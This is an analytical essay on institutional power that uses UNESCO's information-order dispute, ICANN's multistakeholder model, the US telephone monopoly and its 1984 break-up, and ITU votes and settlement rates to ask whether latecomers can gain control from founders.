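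Later, industry groups in the United States, Europe and Japan set up standards bodies that did not need developing countries' consent, and governments moved the opening of telephone markets from the ITU to trade talks. Developing countries also tried to change where negotiations took place. India, Egypt, Yugoslavia and Brazil tried to move the talks on investment to the UN Conference on Trade and Development, where poor countries were influential, but failed. They probably had too little to offer, since the other side had the capital and the largest markets.

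Industrial countries can also keep control by withholding money, because a majority can vote for a programme without being able to pay for it. In the 1950s and 1960s these countries, including the Soviet Union, repeatedly rejected proposals for an ITU fund to develop telephone networks in poor countries. In 1984 an ITU commission reported that nine countries had three-quarters of the world's 600 million telephones. This led to a Centre for Telecommunications Development, but nobody allocated money to it. The centre opened in 1987 with a small staff and relied on modest sums from companies and the World Bank.

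A large contributor can also stop payments that a body already relies on. In the 1970s the US Congress suspended funds for UNESCO over its sanctions against Israel. According to Time's *Waving Goodbye to UNESCO*, the agency softened the sanctions and readmitted Israel in 1976, and American payments resumed the next year. The United States had no formal veto in UNESCO, but withholding money had much the same effect. Big contributors still have this influence. Lachter (2026) reports in *Trump administration touts more than $1B in UN budget cuts* that the American government took credit for cuts that included $550 million from peacekeeping, which all 193 member states had approved.

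A founding member can opt out of a particular rule without leaving the body. ITU recommendations restricted the resale of leased international telephone lines, which protected the income of state operators. In 1980 the US Federal Communications Commission applied its own looser rules to international services without waiting for other countries to agree. Two years later the ITU added a clause to its convention that allowed members to make "special arrangements" among themselves. Opting out also weakens a rule for countries that want to keep it. Mansouri cites the telecommunications scholar William Drake, who pointed out that a state operator would find it harder to refuse an influential company once it could no longer blame a collective obligation.

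Founders can also give newcomers advisory seats, which let them speak but not vote. A separate committee or department can have a similar effect, even if its members vote within it. When the ITU reorganised in the 1990s, it created a development sector alongside the sectors for radio and technical standards. In Mansouri's reading, rich countries expected poor ones to raise their lack of telephones there and to leave the other sectors alone. The development sector had few staff and a small budget.

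### The case against multistakeholder bodies

Advisory seats are common in multistakeholder governance, in which companies, engineers, civil society and governments make rules together. The businessman Lu Heng attacks this model in *The Multi-Stakeholder Mirage*, an opinion piece published on CircleID in July 2026. He distinguishes a stakeholder, whom a decision affects, from a principal, who authorises it. He argues that inviting stakeholders to a meeting does not make them principals, so their participation gives the governing body no mandate to bind anyone.

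Heng's main example is ICANN, which held public elections for some board seats and later abolished them. Its bylaws describe a 15-member advisory committee as the main home for individual internet users. He objects that 15 people can advise on users' interests but cannot represent billions of users. ICANN's 85th public meeting had 2,195 participants, and an average session had 47 people in the room.

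Lipscy quotes Kofi Annan, then UN Secretary-General, who wrote in 2005 that developing countries felt left out of internet governance and found its processes difficult to follow. Well-funded companies can send staff to every meeting, so letting anyone attend may favour those who already have influence.

Heng's company leases internet addresses, which gives him a commercial interest in weakening the bodies that regulate them. His figures also prove less than he suggests, because no international body has a worldwide electorate and a small meeting may still reach a good decision. Users' groups choose one of ICANN's 16 voting directors, so their role is not purely advisory. Heng grants that the model was a useful way to avoid control by states or companies alone. A body of governments would give every state a vote, but it would not necessarily give internet users one, as the fight over news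 at UNESCO showed.

### The fight for a new information order

In the 1970s a few agencies, including Associated Press, Reuters and Agence France-Presse, dominated international news. People in developing countries often read about their neighbours in reports written for Western customers. Their governments saw UNESCO as a better place to challenge this than the ITU. Each UNESCO member had one vote, and by the early 1980s developing countries made up nearly three-quarters of the membership, as Time reported.

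The demands came from the Non-Aligned Movement, a group of states that belonged to neither Cold War bloc. According to Garner (2012), its leaders called on members at Algiers in 1973 to reorganise communication channels left over from colonial rule and to seek a review of press cable rates. The movement's ministers adopted a fuller declaration in New Delhi in 1976, which Nordenstreng (2019) quotes in *The New World Information and Communication Order*. They argued that where a few agencies control the means of information, freedom of information amounts to the freedom of those few. They also set up a pool through which their national news agencies could exchange reports. A month later, a summit of 87 member countries called for a new international order in information.

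Nordenstreng, a Finnish media scholar who took part in the negotiations and sympathises with the demands, describes a partial alliance between developing countries and the Soviet Union, which wanted a UNESCO declaration on the mass media. One draft article suggested that states were responsible for the international activities of media under their jurisdiction. Eastern and developing countries outvoted the West at a drafting meeting. At UNESCO's 1976 conference in Nairobi, the two sides avoided a break by postponing the declaration for two years and setting up a commission under the Irish statesman Seán MacBride.

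American diplomats then tried to win over the developing countries with aid. In 1978 they offered training centres for journalists and broadcasters, and satellite technology for rural areas. Nordenstreng believes they hoped to stop the declaration. The conference still adopted it three weeks later, but only after hard bargaining over the wording.

*Many Voices, One World*, the MacBride commission's 1980 report, criticised industrial countries for using the principle of a free flow of information to defend a flow that ran mostly one way. It also objected to high transmission charges for small countries. That year UNESCO's members, including the United States, agreed on eleven points for a new order. These included reducing imbalances, ending the harmful effects of monopolies "public or private", protecting press freedom and helping developing countries to obtain equipment and training. The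 text set no prices, quotas or deadlines. The members also created the International Programme for the Development of Communication (IPDC), which had grown out of the American offer of aid.

Opponents feared that governments would use the new order to control journalists. Time listed the licensing of journalists among the order's goals and reported that UNESCO retreated under Western pressure. The Heritage Foundation's *The U.S. and UNESCO at a Crossroads* objected that the plan would restrict Western media while barely addressing state monopolies. The agreed text mentioned public monopolies and press freedom, so the criticism was partly unfair. But many of the governments behind the demands favoured state control of the media, and giving them more power would not necessarily have made their citizens freer.

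### The American withdrawal

Ronald Reagan's administration, which took office in 1981, was less willing to compromise. In December 1983 Secretary of State George Shultz gave UNESCO a year's notice that the United States would leave. State Department officials explained the decision in a cable to the Paris embassy (Reagan Library, folder *France (12/26/1983-01/17/1984)*), calling the benefits of membership "few, declining, and replaceable". The United States would stay in the Universal Copyright Convention and spend its UNESCO money on other forms of cooperation. It also hoped to continue in the IPDC, which had come out of a US proposal.

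The officials wanted UNESCO to stop suppressing what they called "minority" views, meaning those of the United States and other Western countries. UNESCO's changes during 1984 did not satisfy them, and the United States withdrew at the end of that year. According to letters in *The United States Withdrawal from UNESCO*, the Americans kept an observer mission in Paris. They had chosen a seat without a vote, and they lost little by it because they could pursue the same work elsewhere.

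The same collection of documents records an earlier departure from UNESCO. Portugal left in 1971 over resolutions about its African colonies and returned in September 1974, a few months after a revolution overthrew its dictatorship. In this case Portugal had changed, rather than the agency. Portugal also contributed much less than the United States, which paid a quarter of the budget, as The MacNeil/Lehrer NewsHour reported. If a member that pays a quarter leaves, the others must raise their contributions by a third to keep spending the same.

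Scholars disagree about the motive. McPhail's *Electronic Colonialism* (1987) attributes the American and British withdrawals to the information order. Nordenstreng calls this a myth and thinks the two governments wanted to warn the world that a majority could not outvote them. The cable supports parts of both accounts. It lists the information order among the complaints, along with budget growth, poor management and Soviet influence, and in it the diplomats ask for more protection for outvoted Western countries. But they also deny any wider retreat from the United Nations, though they had reason to say so because they were writing to reassure France.

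Kroeger, in *UNESCO pullout intent is reform*, reports that Leonard Sussman, a longtime American critic of the information order, preferred to stay in UNESCO and fight for reform from inside, and warned that returning would be difficult. After it left, the United States stayed out for nearly twenty years.

Britain also left, and UNESCO's director-general, Amadou-Mahtar M'Bow, lost his job. The new order became a forbidden subject in the agency. According to The Communication Initiative, after a political confrontation in 1989 UNESCO's media policy combined support for a free press with practical help for media in poorer countries. The IPDC survived, but it was the kind of aid programme that American diplomats had offered as an alternative to new rules. The Norwegian Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Media in Development* (2002) lists its original aims as building communication infrastructure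 and narrowing the gap between countries.

Nordenstreng finds little change in who owned the media or which way news flowed, though some alternative news agencies survived. Developing countries had gained a vote, but they changed little about who got what, and their political gains did not last.

It is less clear that the founders had stripped UNESCO of power. UNESCO had never owned cables, satellites or news agencies, and Mansouri herself notes that its campaign could achieve little without them. The episode is better evidence that a majority can win control of a body that has little power over the matter in dispute.

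UNESCO may also be less vulnerable now. Brookings' *What the US loses by exiting UNESCO* (2025) describes a third American withdrawal, which takes effect on 31 December 2026. In TASS's *UNESCO chief sees US withdrawal as anticipated*, Audrey Azoulay, then UNESCO's head, says the organization has diversified its funding.

### What would count against the critics

Critics can make their theory fit any result. They can say that the founders are in control if latecomers lose a vote, that the latecomers' seats have lost their power if latecomers win and the founders leave, and that the decision was never important if latecomers win and the founders obey.

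The political scientist Robert Dahl raised a similar problem in 1958 about claims that a small elite secretly ran American communities. If the visible leaders turned out not to be an elite, a believer could suppose that hidden leaders stood behind them, and others behind those. Domhoff, a sociologist who studies the American upper class, quotes Dahl's demand that such claims be tested against "an array of specific cases". Domhoff objects that Dahl used a question of method to avoid discussing what researchers had found about elites. Even so, anyone who proposes a theory about decisions should be able to name a decision that would prove it wrong.

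One remedy is to judge a decision's importance before its outcome is known, by what founders did to prevent it. A founder that spends years and money resisting a rule evidently thinks the rule is important. If founders resisted a rule this way and it still passed all three tests of effective authority, the critics would be wrong about that case.

Mansouri's history contains a possible example of latecomers gaining control. In 1985 an ITU conference agreed to guarantee every country at least one satellite position in certain frequency bands, although American officials had argued against this kind of planning. She gives the agreement little weight because it did not affect 17 other space services or the positions already in use. That judgement depends on what the reserved positions were worth and whether the countries that received them could use them. Telephone service, internet names and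 platform rules may offer other examples. One clear example would show that seats can sometimes bring control, though not that latecomers usually win.

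## Telephone companies: did rivals, regulators and users ever take charge?

A telephone company operates within one country, where a legislature, court or regulator can set its prices, break it up or buy it. Latecomers can therefore use national law against a founding company in a way they cannot against a founding state. The history of the United States telephone industry shows what the law can take from such a company and who holds control afterwards. The industry went from private monopoly to open competition, then to regulated monopoly, and was broken up in 1984.

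### Rivals win half the market

The monopoly began with patents. In 1879 the Boston investors who owned Alexander Graham Bell's patents agreed with Western Union, the dominant telegraph company, that it would keep to telegraphy and the investors would keep the telephone (*Telephomania*, 2014). Gabel and Weiman (1998), in *Historical Perspectives on Competition and Interconnection Between Local Exchange Companies*, describe the resulting business as having high prices and few customers, mostly firms and wealthy households in the larger cities.

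The second of Bell's two main patents expired in 1894, and independent companies entered the market quickly, often in small towns and farming districts that Bell had neglected. In January 1894 the United States had 266,000 telephones, and Bell ran 89 percent of them. By January 1908 it had 6.1 million, and Bell's share was 50 percent, according to the Purple Motes blog post *early U.S. telephone competition*. Bell's average charge for local service fell from more than $70 a year to about $31 between 1894 and 1910.

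The rival networks did not connect with each other. Mueller (1997) argues in *Universal Service* that this separation spread the telephone, because each company hurried to sign up people whom the other's customers could not call. By 1920 about 39 percent of American farms had a telephone, compared with 30 percent of all households.

Businesses disliked needing two telephones to reach everyone. The Hotel Oregon in Portland had an independent company's telephones in its 400 rooms and 45 Bell telephones in its public areas, so guests had to walk to the lobby or a hallway to call a Bell subscriber. Bell refused to connect the two switchboards, although they stood in the same room, and offered instead to install a second telephone in every bedroom.

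Theodore Vail, the president of Bell's parent company AT&T, used such complaints to argue for monopoly. His 1907 slogan was "one system, one policy, universal service", by which he meant a single network on which all subscribers could call each other. AT&T bought some independents and licensed others to connect on its own terms. By 1914 Bell's own companies had 55 percent of the country's telephones. Including the licensed independents, the Bell System's share had risen from 63 to 85 percent in seven years.

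### How regulation came to protect the monopoly

AT&T's purchases led to antitrust lawsuits, and the Postmaster General began drafting a bill with two congressmen to nationalise the long-distance lines. Nathan Kingsbury, an AT&T vice-president, headed off both threats with a letter to the Justice Department on 19 December 1913. In the letter, known as the Kingsbury Commitment, the company promised to sell its stake in Western Union, stop buying competing telephone companies and let independents use its long-distance lines. President Wilson (1913), in *Woodrow Wilson to James Clark McReynolds*, called it "very gratifying" that AT&T had volunteered.

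The promise about long-distance lines did little to help the independents. It covered only exchanges more than fifty miles apart, and 95 percent of calls went shorter distances. An independent had to build its own line to the nearest Bell exchange and pay ten cents on top of the normal charge for each call, and Bell's subscribers still could not call the independent's subscribers. Mueller found no evidence that any sizeable independent accepted the offer.

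The ban on purchases held Bell back for about three years, but by then customers were moving to whichever network was larger. In Buffalo, New York, Bell had nearly three times as many subscribers as the independent Federal Telephone Company. Federal advertised its lower rates and installed automatic switching, but it still lost subscribers. In nearby Jamestown, where Federal was the larger company, it gained on Bell. The network effect in Arthur's model thus favored the founder in Buffalo and the newcomer in Jamestown. The companies then traded territories, with Bell taking Buffalo and the independents taking Rochester and Jamestown. The Justice Department generally accepted such swaps as long as Bell's share of the nation's telephones did not grow.

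Most voters wanted a unified service, though not necessarily one owned by Bell. In Los Angeles in 1915, they voted by 63,194 to 14,921 to make the two telephone companies connect their networks, and by about 30,000 to 20,000 against a city takeover. But the city's engineer had already reported that running a centre to switch calls between the networks would cost $500,000 to $600,000 a year, about a third of the companies' combined revenue. When Bell's franchise expired, the city used the opportunity to require a merger instead, and from May 1917 a Bell-owned company ran the whole system.

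Bell had good reason to prefer mergers to connection. Its main attraction was its national network, and customers who could reach that network from a rival's telephone would no longer need one from Bell. When Wisconsin regulators ordered the two networks in La Crosse to connect, subscribers left Bell over the next four years until its exchange closed. Connection did not always preserve competition. In Janesville, also in Wisconsin, market shares stabilised after a similar order, but the companies merged anyway. Gabel and Weiman argue that connection agreements generally allowed companies to divide the market and stop competing for new customers. The number of telephones grew by 23.7 percent a year between 1894 and 1907, and by 5.1 percent a year afterwards.

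Congress removed the remaining federal obstacles to telephone mergers in 1921 with the Willis-Graham Act. State regulators kept out new competitors. In 1912 a company asked to serve the village of New Washington, Ohio, at lower rates than the existing company. The village government supported the request, but the state commission refused it. In another Ohio case that year, a judge held that the law was meant to confine service to "one well regulated company".

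Mueller thinks state and federal governments let Bell's monopoly form because users, above all businesses, wanted a single network. Some historians blame Bell's predatory tactics, but Mueller objects that large independents had survived in several cities and that governments could have used antitrust law to block the mergers. Bell still steered the outcome by withholding connection until a merger was the only way to get it. Governments could probably have used national law to take control from Bell in these years, but they did not want to.

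Once competition had gone, the regulators meant to replace it proved weak. The Interstate Commerce Commission had overseen calls between states since 1910, but Congress gave it too little money to do the job. In 1934 the lawyer for a House committee described AT&T as "more powerful and skilled than any State government" it dealt with. That year Congress created the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) to take over regulating interstate calls.

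### How regulation opened the network

For two decades the FCC accepted AT&T's rule that subscribers could not attach any device the telephone company had not supplied. Since 1921 a small firm called Hush-A-Phone had sold a cup that snapped onto the telephone and kept conversations private. AT&T told dealers and users that its rules prohibited the cup, and claimed the right to cut off service to anyone who broke them. Hush-A-Phone complained to the FCC in December 1948. Seven years later the FCC found that the cup did not damage any equipment, but ruled for AT&T because the cup could make the speaker's voice fainter and less clear.

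An appeals court overturned this decision in *Hush-a-phone Corporation and Harry C. Tuttle, Petitioners, v. United States of America* (Bazelon, 1956). Judge Bazelon pointed out that a caller could produce the same muffled sound with a cupped hand, and that it affected only the two people talking. He held that subscribers could use their telephones in ways that were "privately beneficial without being publicly detrimental". He also noted that delay helped the founder, AT&T, which could sell its own equipment until the FCC told it to stop, while a competitor had to wait for permission to start.

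AT&T then changed its rules so little that they still banned the next inventor's device, Thomas Carter's Carterfone, which linked a telephone to a two-way radio so that a caller could talk to someone in a vehicle. In *Use of the Carterfone Device in Message Toll Telephone Service* (Johnson, 1968), the FCC struck down the ban and held that it had been unlawful from the start. AT&T argued that it could not be responsible for the network unless it controlled every part. The FCC answered that the company could set technical standards and ban harmful devices, but not harmless ones.

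The economic historian Temin describes a change of mind inside the FCC. Bernard Strassburg, an FCC official who was studying how computers would use telephone lines, now required AT&T to explain exactly how a device would damage the network. Large customers also supported Carter, and the oil industry's and retailers' associations joined the case on his side. *Theory before Policy* notes that big companies had needed cheaper and more powerful networks since the 1950s, and that telephone companies were slow to see this.

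AT&T gave way slowly. It insisted that customers connect their equipment through a protective device that only it supplied, and competitors complained that the devices arrived late. State regulators were still helping the company. According to the website History of Computer Communications, they reported in 1973 that customers' own equipment had harmed telephone service, based on 1,523 cases from AT&T's data. The protective devices became unnecessary only in 1979, 31 years after Hush-A-Phone's complaint, when the FCC had set up a system for registering approved equipment. Customers kept the freedom to connect their own equipment.

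Long-distance calls were worth more to AT&T. In 1963 Jack Goeken applied to build a microwave radio route between St. Louis and Chicago, partly to serve truckers, as Hagley's *McGowan at MCI* describes. The FCC approved his company, MCI, by a vote of four to three in August 1969, according to *MCI Communications Corporation*. MCI could sell private lines, which connected a firm's offices in the two cities at a flat monthly rate. The FCC refused when MCI later tried to sell a service very close to ordinary long-distance calls, but an appeals court overruled it in 1977, as one had in the Hush-A-Phone case. Regulation opened the network partly because judges forced the FCC to go further than it wanted.

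### The 1984 break-up

The government had tried to divide AT&T once before, suing in 1949 to separate it from Western Electric, which made its equipment. Greene (1983), in *United States v. American Telephone & Telegraph Co*, recounts how AT&T wrote a letter for the Secretary of Defense to send to the Attorney General, warning that separation would harm defence projects. According to AT&T's lawyer, the Attorney General said that "a way ought to be found to get rid of the case". In the 1956 settlement AT&T kept Western Electric but agreed to license its patents and stay out of other businesses, which came to include computers.

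The Justice Department sued AT&T again in 1974. By then AT&T was the largest company in the world, and Time reported that it ran about 82 percent of American telephones, while 1,618 independents ran the rest. Like the state operators abroad, AT&T kept local and rural service cheap by charging other customers more. It argued that competitors would take the profitable customers and leave nobody to pay for the others.

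William Baxter, who ran the department's antitrust division under President Reagan, saw these cross-subsidies as the problem. A company could use steady profits from a local monopoly to undercut rivals in competitive markets. According to the Federal Judicial Center's *The Breakup of "Ma Bell"*, the Defense and Commerce departments wanted Reagan to drop the case, but Baxter continued. In September 1981 the trial judge, Harold Greene, wrote that the government's evidence showed violations over a long period. AT&T settled four months later.

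AT&T gave up its 22 local companies, which became seven regional ones on 1 January 1984. It kept its long-distance business, Western Electric and its laboratories, and it could now sell computers. Most newspapers reported this as a victory for AT&T. The company partly chose the terms, but only after resisting for seven years and under the threat of losing Western Electric, so the break-up counts as action taken over a founder's objection.

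The Telecommunications Act of 1996 ended the separation between local and long-distance companies by allowing them into each other's markets. It also required local companies to share parts of their networks with rivals. In *The Telecommunications Act of 1996 at 30* (Jamison, 2026), Reed Hundt, who chaired the FCC at the time, defends the sharing rules as necessary for competition. Jamison and another contributor, Adam Thierer, believe the rules produced years of litigation and little competition. The economist John Mayo points to lower prices and more than $2 trillion of private investment since the Act, but accepts that the Act's effect is hard to measure because the internet and mobile phones arrived at the same time.

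One of the seven regional companies, SBC, bought two others, then bought AT&T itself for $16 billion in 2005 and took its name. It bought a fourth regional company the next year. Two more merged into what became Verizon. Verizon also bought MCI, so a company that had done much to open the long-distance market became part of a descendant of the Bell System. Brookings' *Governing the AI transition* (2026) concludes that "scale won" in the thirty years after the Act.

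### Two readings of 1984

On one reading, the law ended the path dependence that had kept Bell dominant. Sunk costs, network effects and regulators who kept competitors out had protected Bell's monopoly, which did not weaken much until the state intervened. The national monopoly has not come back. Customers can buy a telephone from anyone, and today's AT&T competes with Verizon and hundreds of smaller providers. A former subsidiary bought the old parent company.

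On the other reading, control only passed among large firms. The regional companies profited from higher local rates and the high prices they charged long-distance companies to reach local customers. Customers paid more for service and reported being less satisfied with it. AT&T's executives had given up the local companies as their least profitable business, but those companies owned the lines into people's homes, which were hard to duplicate. Through those lines, the regional companies kept and used the advantage that came from the founding allocation.

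The first reading fits equipment and long-distance calls, and the second fits local lines. Even on the first reading, courts, regulators and other companies gained control. Users benefited from some of their decisions but did not make them.

### When the state buys the network

A government can also take ownership. The United States tried this briefly, when the Post Office ran the telephone system from August 1918 to August 1919, according to Broadband Breakfast's *The Kingsbury Commitment Promised Competition. AT&T Got 98% of Long Distance*. During that year, cities asked the Postmaster General to approve more mergers, and he did not divide the industry. The companies then got their networks back.

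Argentina went much further. In 1946, Juan Perón's government bought the country's largest telephone company for about $95 million from International Telephone and Telegraph (ITT), an American firm with no connection to AT&T. The purchase gave the state formal authority to appoint the managers, set domestic rates and decide where to build, although it still had to share the income from international calls with foreign operators. ITT had agreed to the sale, and the government still needed its help to run the network. The company kept a ten-year contract to provide technical advice and equipment.

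State ownership of Argentina's telephone network lasted 44 years. By the 1980s many people waited years for a line, and the government was deep in debt. In 1990 it sold the network in two halves, one to a group led by Spain's Telefónica and the other to a group led by France Télécom and Italy's STET, each with a temporary monopoly in its half of the country. The French and Italian companies were state-owned, so part of the network passed from the Argentine state's control to that of other states. Nationalisation had taken the network from its foreign owner, but it gave people waiting for telephones no way to overrule the managers.

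### What users and workers gained

Farmers came closest to governing their own telephones, though only on a small scale. In the early 1900s many built lines with their neighbours because Bell showed little interest in serving them. The share of farms with a telephone had fallen to about a quarter by 1940. In 1949 Congress extended to telephones the cheap federal loans that had brought electricity to rural areas, and local people formed more cooperatives, in which each member has one vote for the board. Members can set rates and decide where to build, but they depend on other companies to carry calls beyond their area.

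City households had less influence. In a small 1916 survey in Los Angeles, all 50 businessmen said that having two telephone systems troubled them, while a third of the 50 housewives said it did not. Mergers mostly suited the businessmen. In Buffalo, the cheapest household line, shared by four homes, had cost $24 a year. The plan for the merged company kept that price but added a limit of 600 calls and charged four cents for each further call.

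AT&T's workers won better jobs without gaining any authority over the company. AT&T, the country's largest private employer, confined most women to jobs as operators and clerks and hired few black workers for skilled posts. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission could not yet sue employers, so in December 1970 it intervened when AT&T asked the FCC for higher rates, and argued that the FCC should not grant them to a company that discriminated.

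AT&T signed a consent decree in January 1973. It paid about $15 million in back pay to some 15,000 workers, most of them women. It also raised the wages of others and accepted targets for hiring and promotion. Women began repairing lines, and men began working as operators. Federal agencies negotiated the terms and checked whether the company met them. The main union, the Communications Workers of America, challenged the decree in court and lost. It objected that the targets could override seniority. The decree expired in 1979. Many workers kept the careers it had opened to them, but they had no say in what AT&T did next, and automation was already eliminating operators' jobs.

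### How far each group got

The table grades each group only on its own authority, so when a court rules for an inventor, the court counts as having the power to decide and the inventor as having only a voice.

| Group | Highest degree of authority | Acted over the founder's objection? | Changed who got what? | Lasted? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent companies | Rule, over their own exchanges | Yes | Yes, half of all telephones by 1908 | Only as local monopolies |
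| Regulators before 1956 | Rule, mostly on paper | Sometimes, in the states | Little | No |
| Courts, FCC and Justice Department from 1956 | Rule | Yes | Yes | Yes for equipment, partly for the break-up |
| Equipment makers | Voice | Yes, through the courts and the FCC | Yes | Yes |
| MCI | Voice | Yes, through the courts and the FCC | Yes | No, Verizon bought it |
| Argentine state | Rule | Partly, since ITT agreed to sell | Yes | 44 years |
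| City households | Vote, in local referendums | No | Service improved, at a price | Service only |
| Rural cooperatives | Rule, over their own lines | No, Bell had stayed away | Yes | Yes |
| Women and minority workers | Voice | Yes, through federal agencies | Yes, jobs and pay | Careers did, the decree did not |

The American courts and agencies get the highest grade, but whether they count as latecomers is debatable. The same government had granted Bell's patents, approved its mergers and enforced its ban on other firms' equipment. On that view, the 1984 breakup of the Bell System was the government withdrawing support from a company it had helped to establish.

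## The International Telecommunication Union: does a majority of votes bring control?

No court or parliament has authority over the ITU's member governments, as American courts had over AT&T, so a newcomer has to persuade the other members or outvote them. Developing countries gained the votes to do so around the 1960s, when newly independent countries joined and put them in the majority. Each had one vote, the same as France or the United States.

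*The International Telecommunications Union* (Codding, 1995) treats the union as a model of how smaller, poorer countries can take part as equals. Mansouri thinks it helped impose a market system that those countries opposed. They disagree partly because Codding looked mainly at what ITU conferences decided, while Mansouri looked mainly at who owned the networks and profited from them.

### A union of state monopolies

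Twenty European states founded the International Telegraph Union in Paris in 1865. They adopted Morse code, fixed the opening hours of telegraph offices and chose the French franc for settling accounts between countries. According to Codding, they decided against a permanent secretariat because they feared the French emperor, Napoleon III, would control it. The next conference, in Vienna, set one up in neutral Switzerland.

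The telegraph was a state monopoly across most of continental Europe, and Mansouri argues that governments created the union more to protect these monopolies than to connect their networks. Britain and the United States left the telegraph to private companies and stayed outside. Britain joined in 1868, when it was nationalising its inland telegraphs and wanted to represent its interests in India. That year the members accepted a British proposal that European governments could also vote on behalf of their colonies. Private companies could sign the convention but could not help set standards, and from 1872 they could attend meetings without a vote.

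London cast India's vote, which gave Britain a second vote and Indians no authority. But the rule of one vote for each member remained after the colonies became independent, and they could then use their votes against the governments that had once cast them. The founders had given up little under this rule when the members were 20 European states. Path dependence usually protects founders, but in this case it favoured latecomers.

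### A majority without a budget

From about 1965 the developing countries campaigned for a special fund for telecommunications, ITU offices in their regions and a department for technical assistance, all paid for from the regular budget, to which every member contributes. The plenipotentiary conference, where all the members meet to decide the union's structure and finances, granted none of these requests at its 1965 meeting in Montreux. It did exclude South Africa, which has since returned, from ITU meetings because of apartheid. The majority could therefore punish a member, which cost the rich countries nothing, before it could change how the union spent its money.

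At the next conference, in Spain in 1973, the members created a development fund financed by voluntary contributions. The head of the American delegation had warned that if the fund came out of the regular budget, "the U.S. would not be able to contribute to it". He added that the conduct of many developing countries had made other members doubt whether the union still deserved major support. According to Mansouri, plenipotentiary conferences normally worked by consensus, so the majority's votes served mainly as a threat, and the Americans could threaten in turn to withhold money. The voluntary fund never became an important source of income for developing countries.

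They tried again in Nairobi in 1982, better prepared and with the advantage of meeting in a developing country. The rich countries again defeated a proposal for a fund in the regular budget. The conference replaced the old voluntary fund, which had attracted little money, with a new voluntary programme that could also accept training or equipment. It asked only for a study of the costs and benefits of regional offices.

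Codding counts two victories at Nairobi. The members rewrote the opening paragraph of the ITU's convention to make technical assistance one of the union's purposes, a change he regards as mainly symbolic. They also listed more than a dozen kinds of development work that the regular budget could pay for. This was a practical gain, and it weakened the principle the Americans had defended nine years earlier.

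The Nairobi conference also set up the commission that later counted how few telephones there were outside nine rich countries. Its report of December 1984, *The Missing Link*, is usually called the Maitland report, after the British diplomat who chaired the commission. The commission estimated that developing countries would need $12 billion of investment a year to reach the standard it proposed. It had no means of raising the money, but the publicity helped the developing countries at the next conference.

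### The bureau won at Nice

At Nice in 1989 Ethiopia proposed a Telecommunication Development Bureau, funded from the regular budget. The Ethiopian delegate argued that development was one of the ITU's three main functions but had never been given the same standing as technical standards and radio. The rich countries objected immediately, and the dispute almost stopped the conference. It also delayed the elections for the heads of the two technical committees and for the radio frequency board. Industrial countries relied on those bodies, so the delay gave developing countries bargaining power.

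Eight days before the conference ended, its chairman presented a compromise he had negotiated with both sides. The bureau would start at once with 15 million Swiss francs, rising to 22.5 million within five years, and would take over an existing department for technical cooperation. In return, the conference would make no other changes to the ITU's structure, and a committee would study how the whole organisation worked. The elections could then go ahead.

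Ninety countries supported the deal, including France, West Germany and the Scandinavian states. The United States, Britain, the Soviet Union and Japan remained opposed. The Soviet Union had sided with developing countries in the UNESCO dispute over news, but the dispute at Nice was over a budget to which the Soviet Union contributed.

At Nice, the developing countries won a decision that four of the strongest members opposed and that moved money, which critics of voting majorities say they cannot do. The change lasted, as a 1992 conference gave development its own sector and members still elect the bureau's director. This was the power to rule, the highest degree of authority that developing countries reached in the ITU as a whole, but they held it over a small sum. Some of the 15 million francs may have replaced money that the old department was already spending. Even if all of it was new,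 it came to about a thousandth of the yearly investment that the Maitland commission had called for. The commission had never expected the ITU to supply most of that, but the comparison shows how little money the votes could direct.

Four rich countries fought the bureau in 1989, which is hard to reconcile with Mansouri's suspicion that rich countries meant the development sector to contain poor countries' complaints. The four may have found the arrangement convenient after they lost.

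### What an international call earned

Developing countries were receiving much larger sums from international telephone calls. An international call uses the networks of two companies, but only the caller's company charges the caller. The two companies therefore agree on a settlement rate, a fee per minute that the caller's company owes the other for completing the call. From time to time they add up the minutes in each direction, and the company that sent more minutes pays for the difference.

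Suppose an American carrier sends 100 minutes of calls to a poor country and receives 20, at a settlement rate of 50 cents a minute. The American carrier owes $50 and the foreign operator owes $10, so the American carrier pays a net $40.

The foreign operator could keep the rate high because it was usually a state monopoly, and nobody could call a telephone in its country without using its network. The operator also gained by making its own customers' calls abroad expensive. If lower prices led them to make 60 minutes of calls instead of 20, its settlement income would fall from $40 to $20. Part of the surplus therefore came from people in the poor country calling less than they would have liked.

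In 1996 American carriers paid out over $5 billion more in these payments than they received. The ITU estimated that the net flow from developed to developing countries between 1993 and 1998 was around $40 billion, or hundreds of times the Development Bureau's budget. Some governments used the money to build networks, and others spent it on other needs. Developing countries received the money because they controlled the only way to reach their subscribers and because people in rich countries made more calls, and few had won it in a vote.

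### The American order of 1997

The FCC had no authority over foreign operators, so it regulated what American carriers could pay them. Its order of August 1997 set these limits:

| Countries, by income | Most an American carrier could pay per minute | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| High | 15 cents | Start of 1999 |
| Middle | 19 cents | Start of 2000 or 2001 |
| Low | 23 cents | Start of 2002 |
| Fewer than one telephone line per 100 people | 23 cents | Start of 2003 |

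In the example, the American carrier would now pay 23 cents a minute on a difference of 80 minutes, or $18.40 instead of $40. The foreign operator would need a difference of about 174 minutes to earn $40 again.

The operator could refuse the new rate and stop completing American calls, but then it would get nothing. As in the game Krasner used, $18.40 is better than nothing, however unfair the choice looks. The United States was in a strong position because it sent much more traffic than it received. A country with balanced traffic would have gained little from a cap, because it would have lost on incoming calls what it saved on outgoing ones.

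Foreign governments and telephone companies challenged the order in an American court. The companies included Cable & Wireless, the British firm that had once run the British Empire's telecommunications. In 1999 a federal appeals court upheld the order, ruling that the FCC was regulating only American carriers. The foreign governments had votes in the ITU but not at the FCC, and the ITU's recommendations on telephone charges were not binding.

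The FCC had a good argument on substance. Settlement rates were far above the cost of completing a call, and the people who paid them included immigrants on modest wages phoning home. Its position was weak on procedure, because each call involved two countries and only one of them set the price. The loss to developing countries is hard to measure. Cheaper calls encouraged people to talk longer, which recovered some of the income, and rates were already under pressure from new competitors and from services that let customers avoid their national operator's prices.

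Settlement income was large enough to matter to a national budget, but it depended on the other side's willingness to go on paying, and the United States could limit it on its own. The Development Bureau was smaller but more secure, because removing it would have needed the agreement of the majority that had created it.

### Trade talks without equal votes

Six months before the FCC's order, 69 governments had agreed in the World Trade Organization (WTO) to open their markets for basic telephone service. Governments had begun to negotiate on services in the trade talks of the 1980s, and their 1994 agreement on trade in services included an annex on telecommunications. According to Mansouri, the countries that made commitments under these agreements accounted for 93 percent of the world's telecommunications market.

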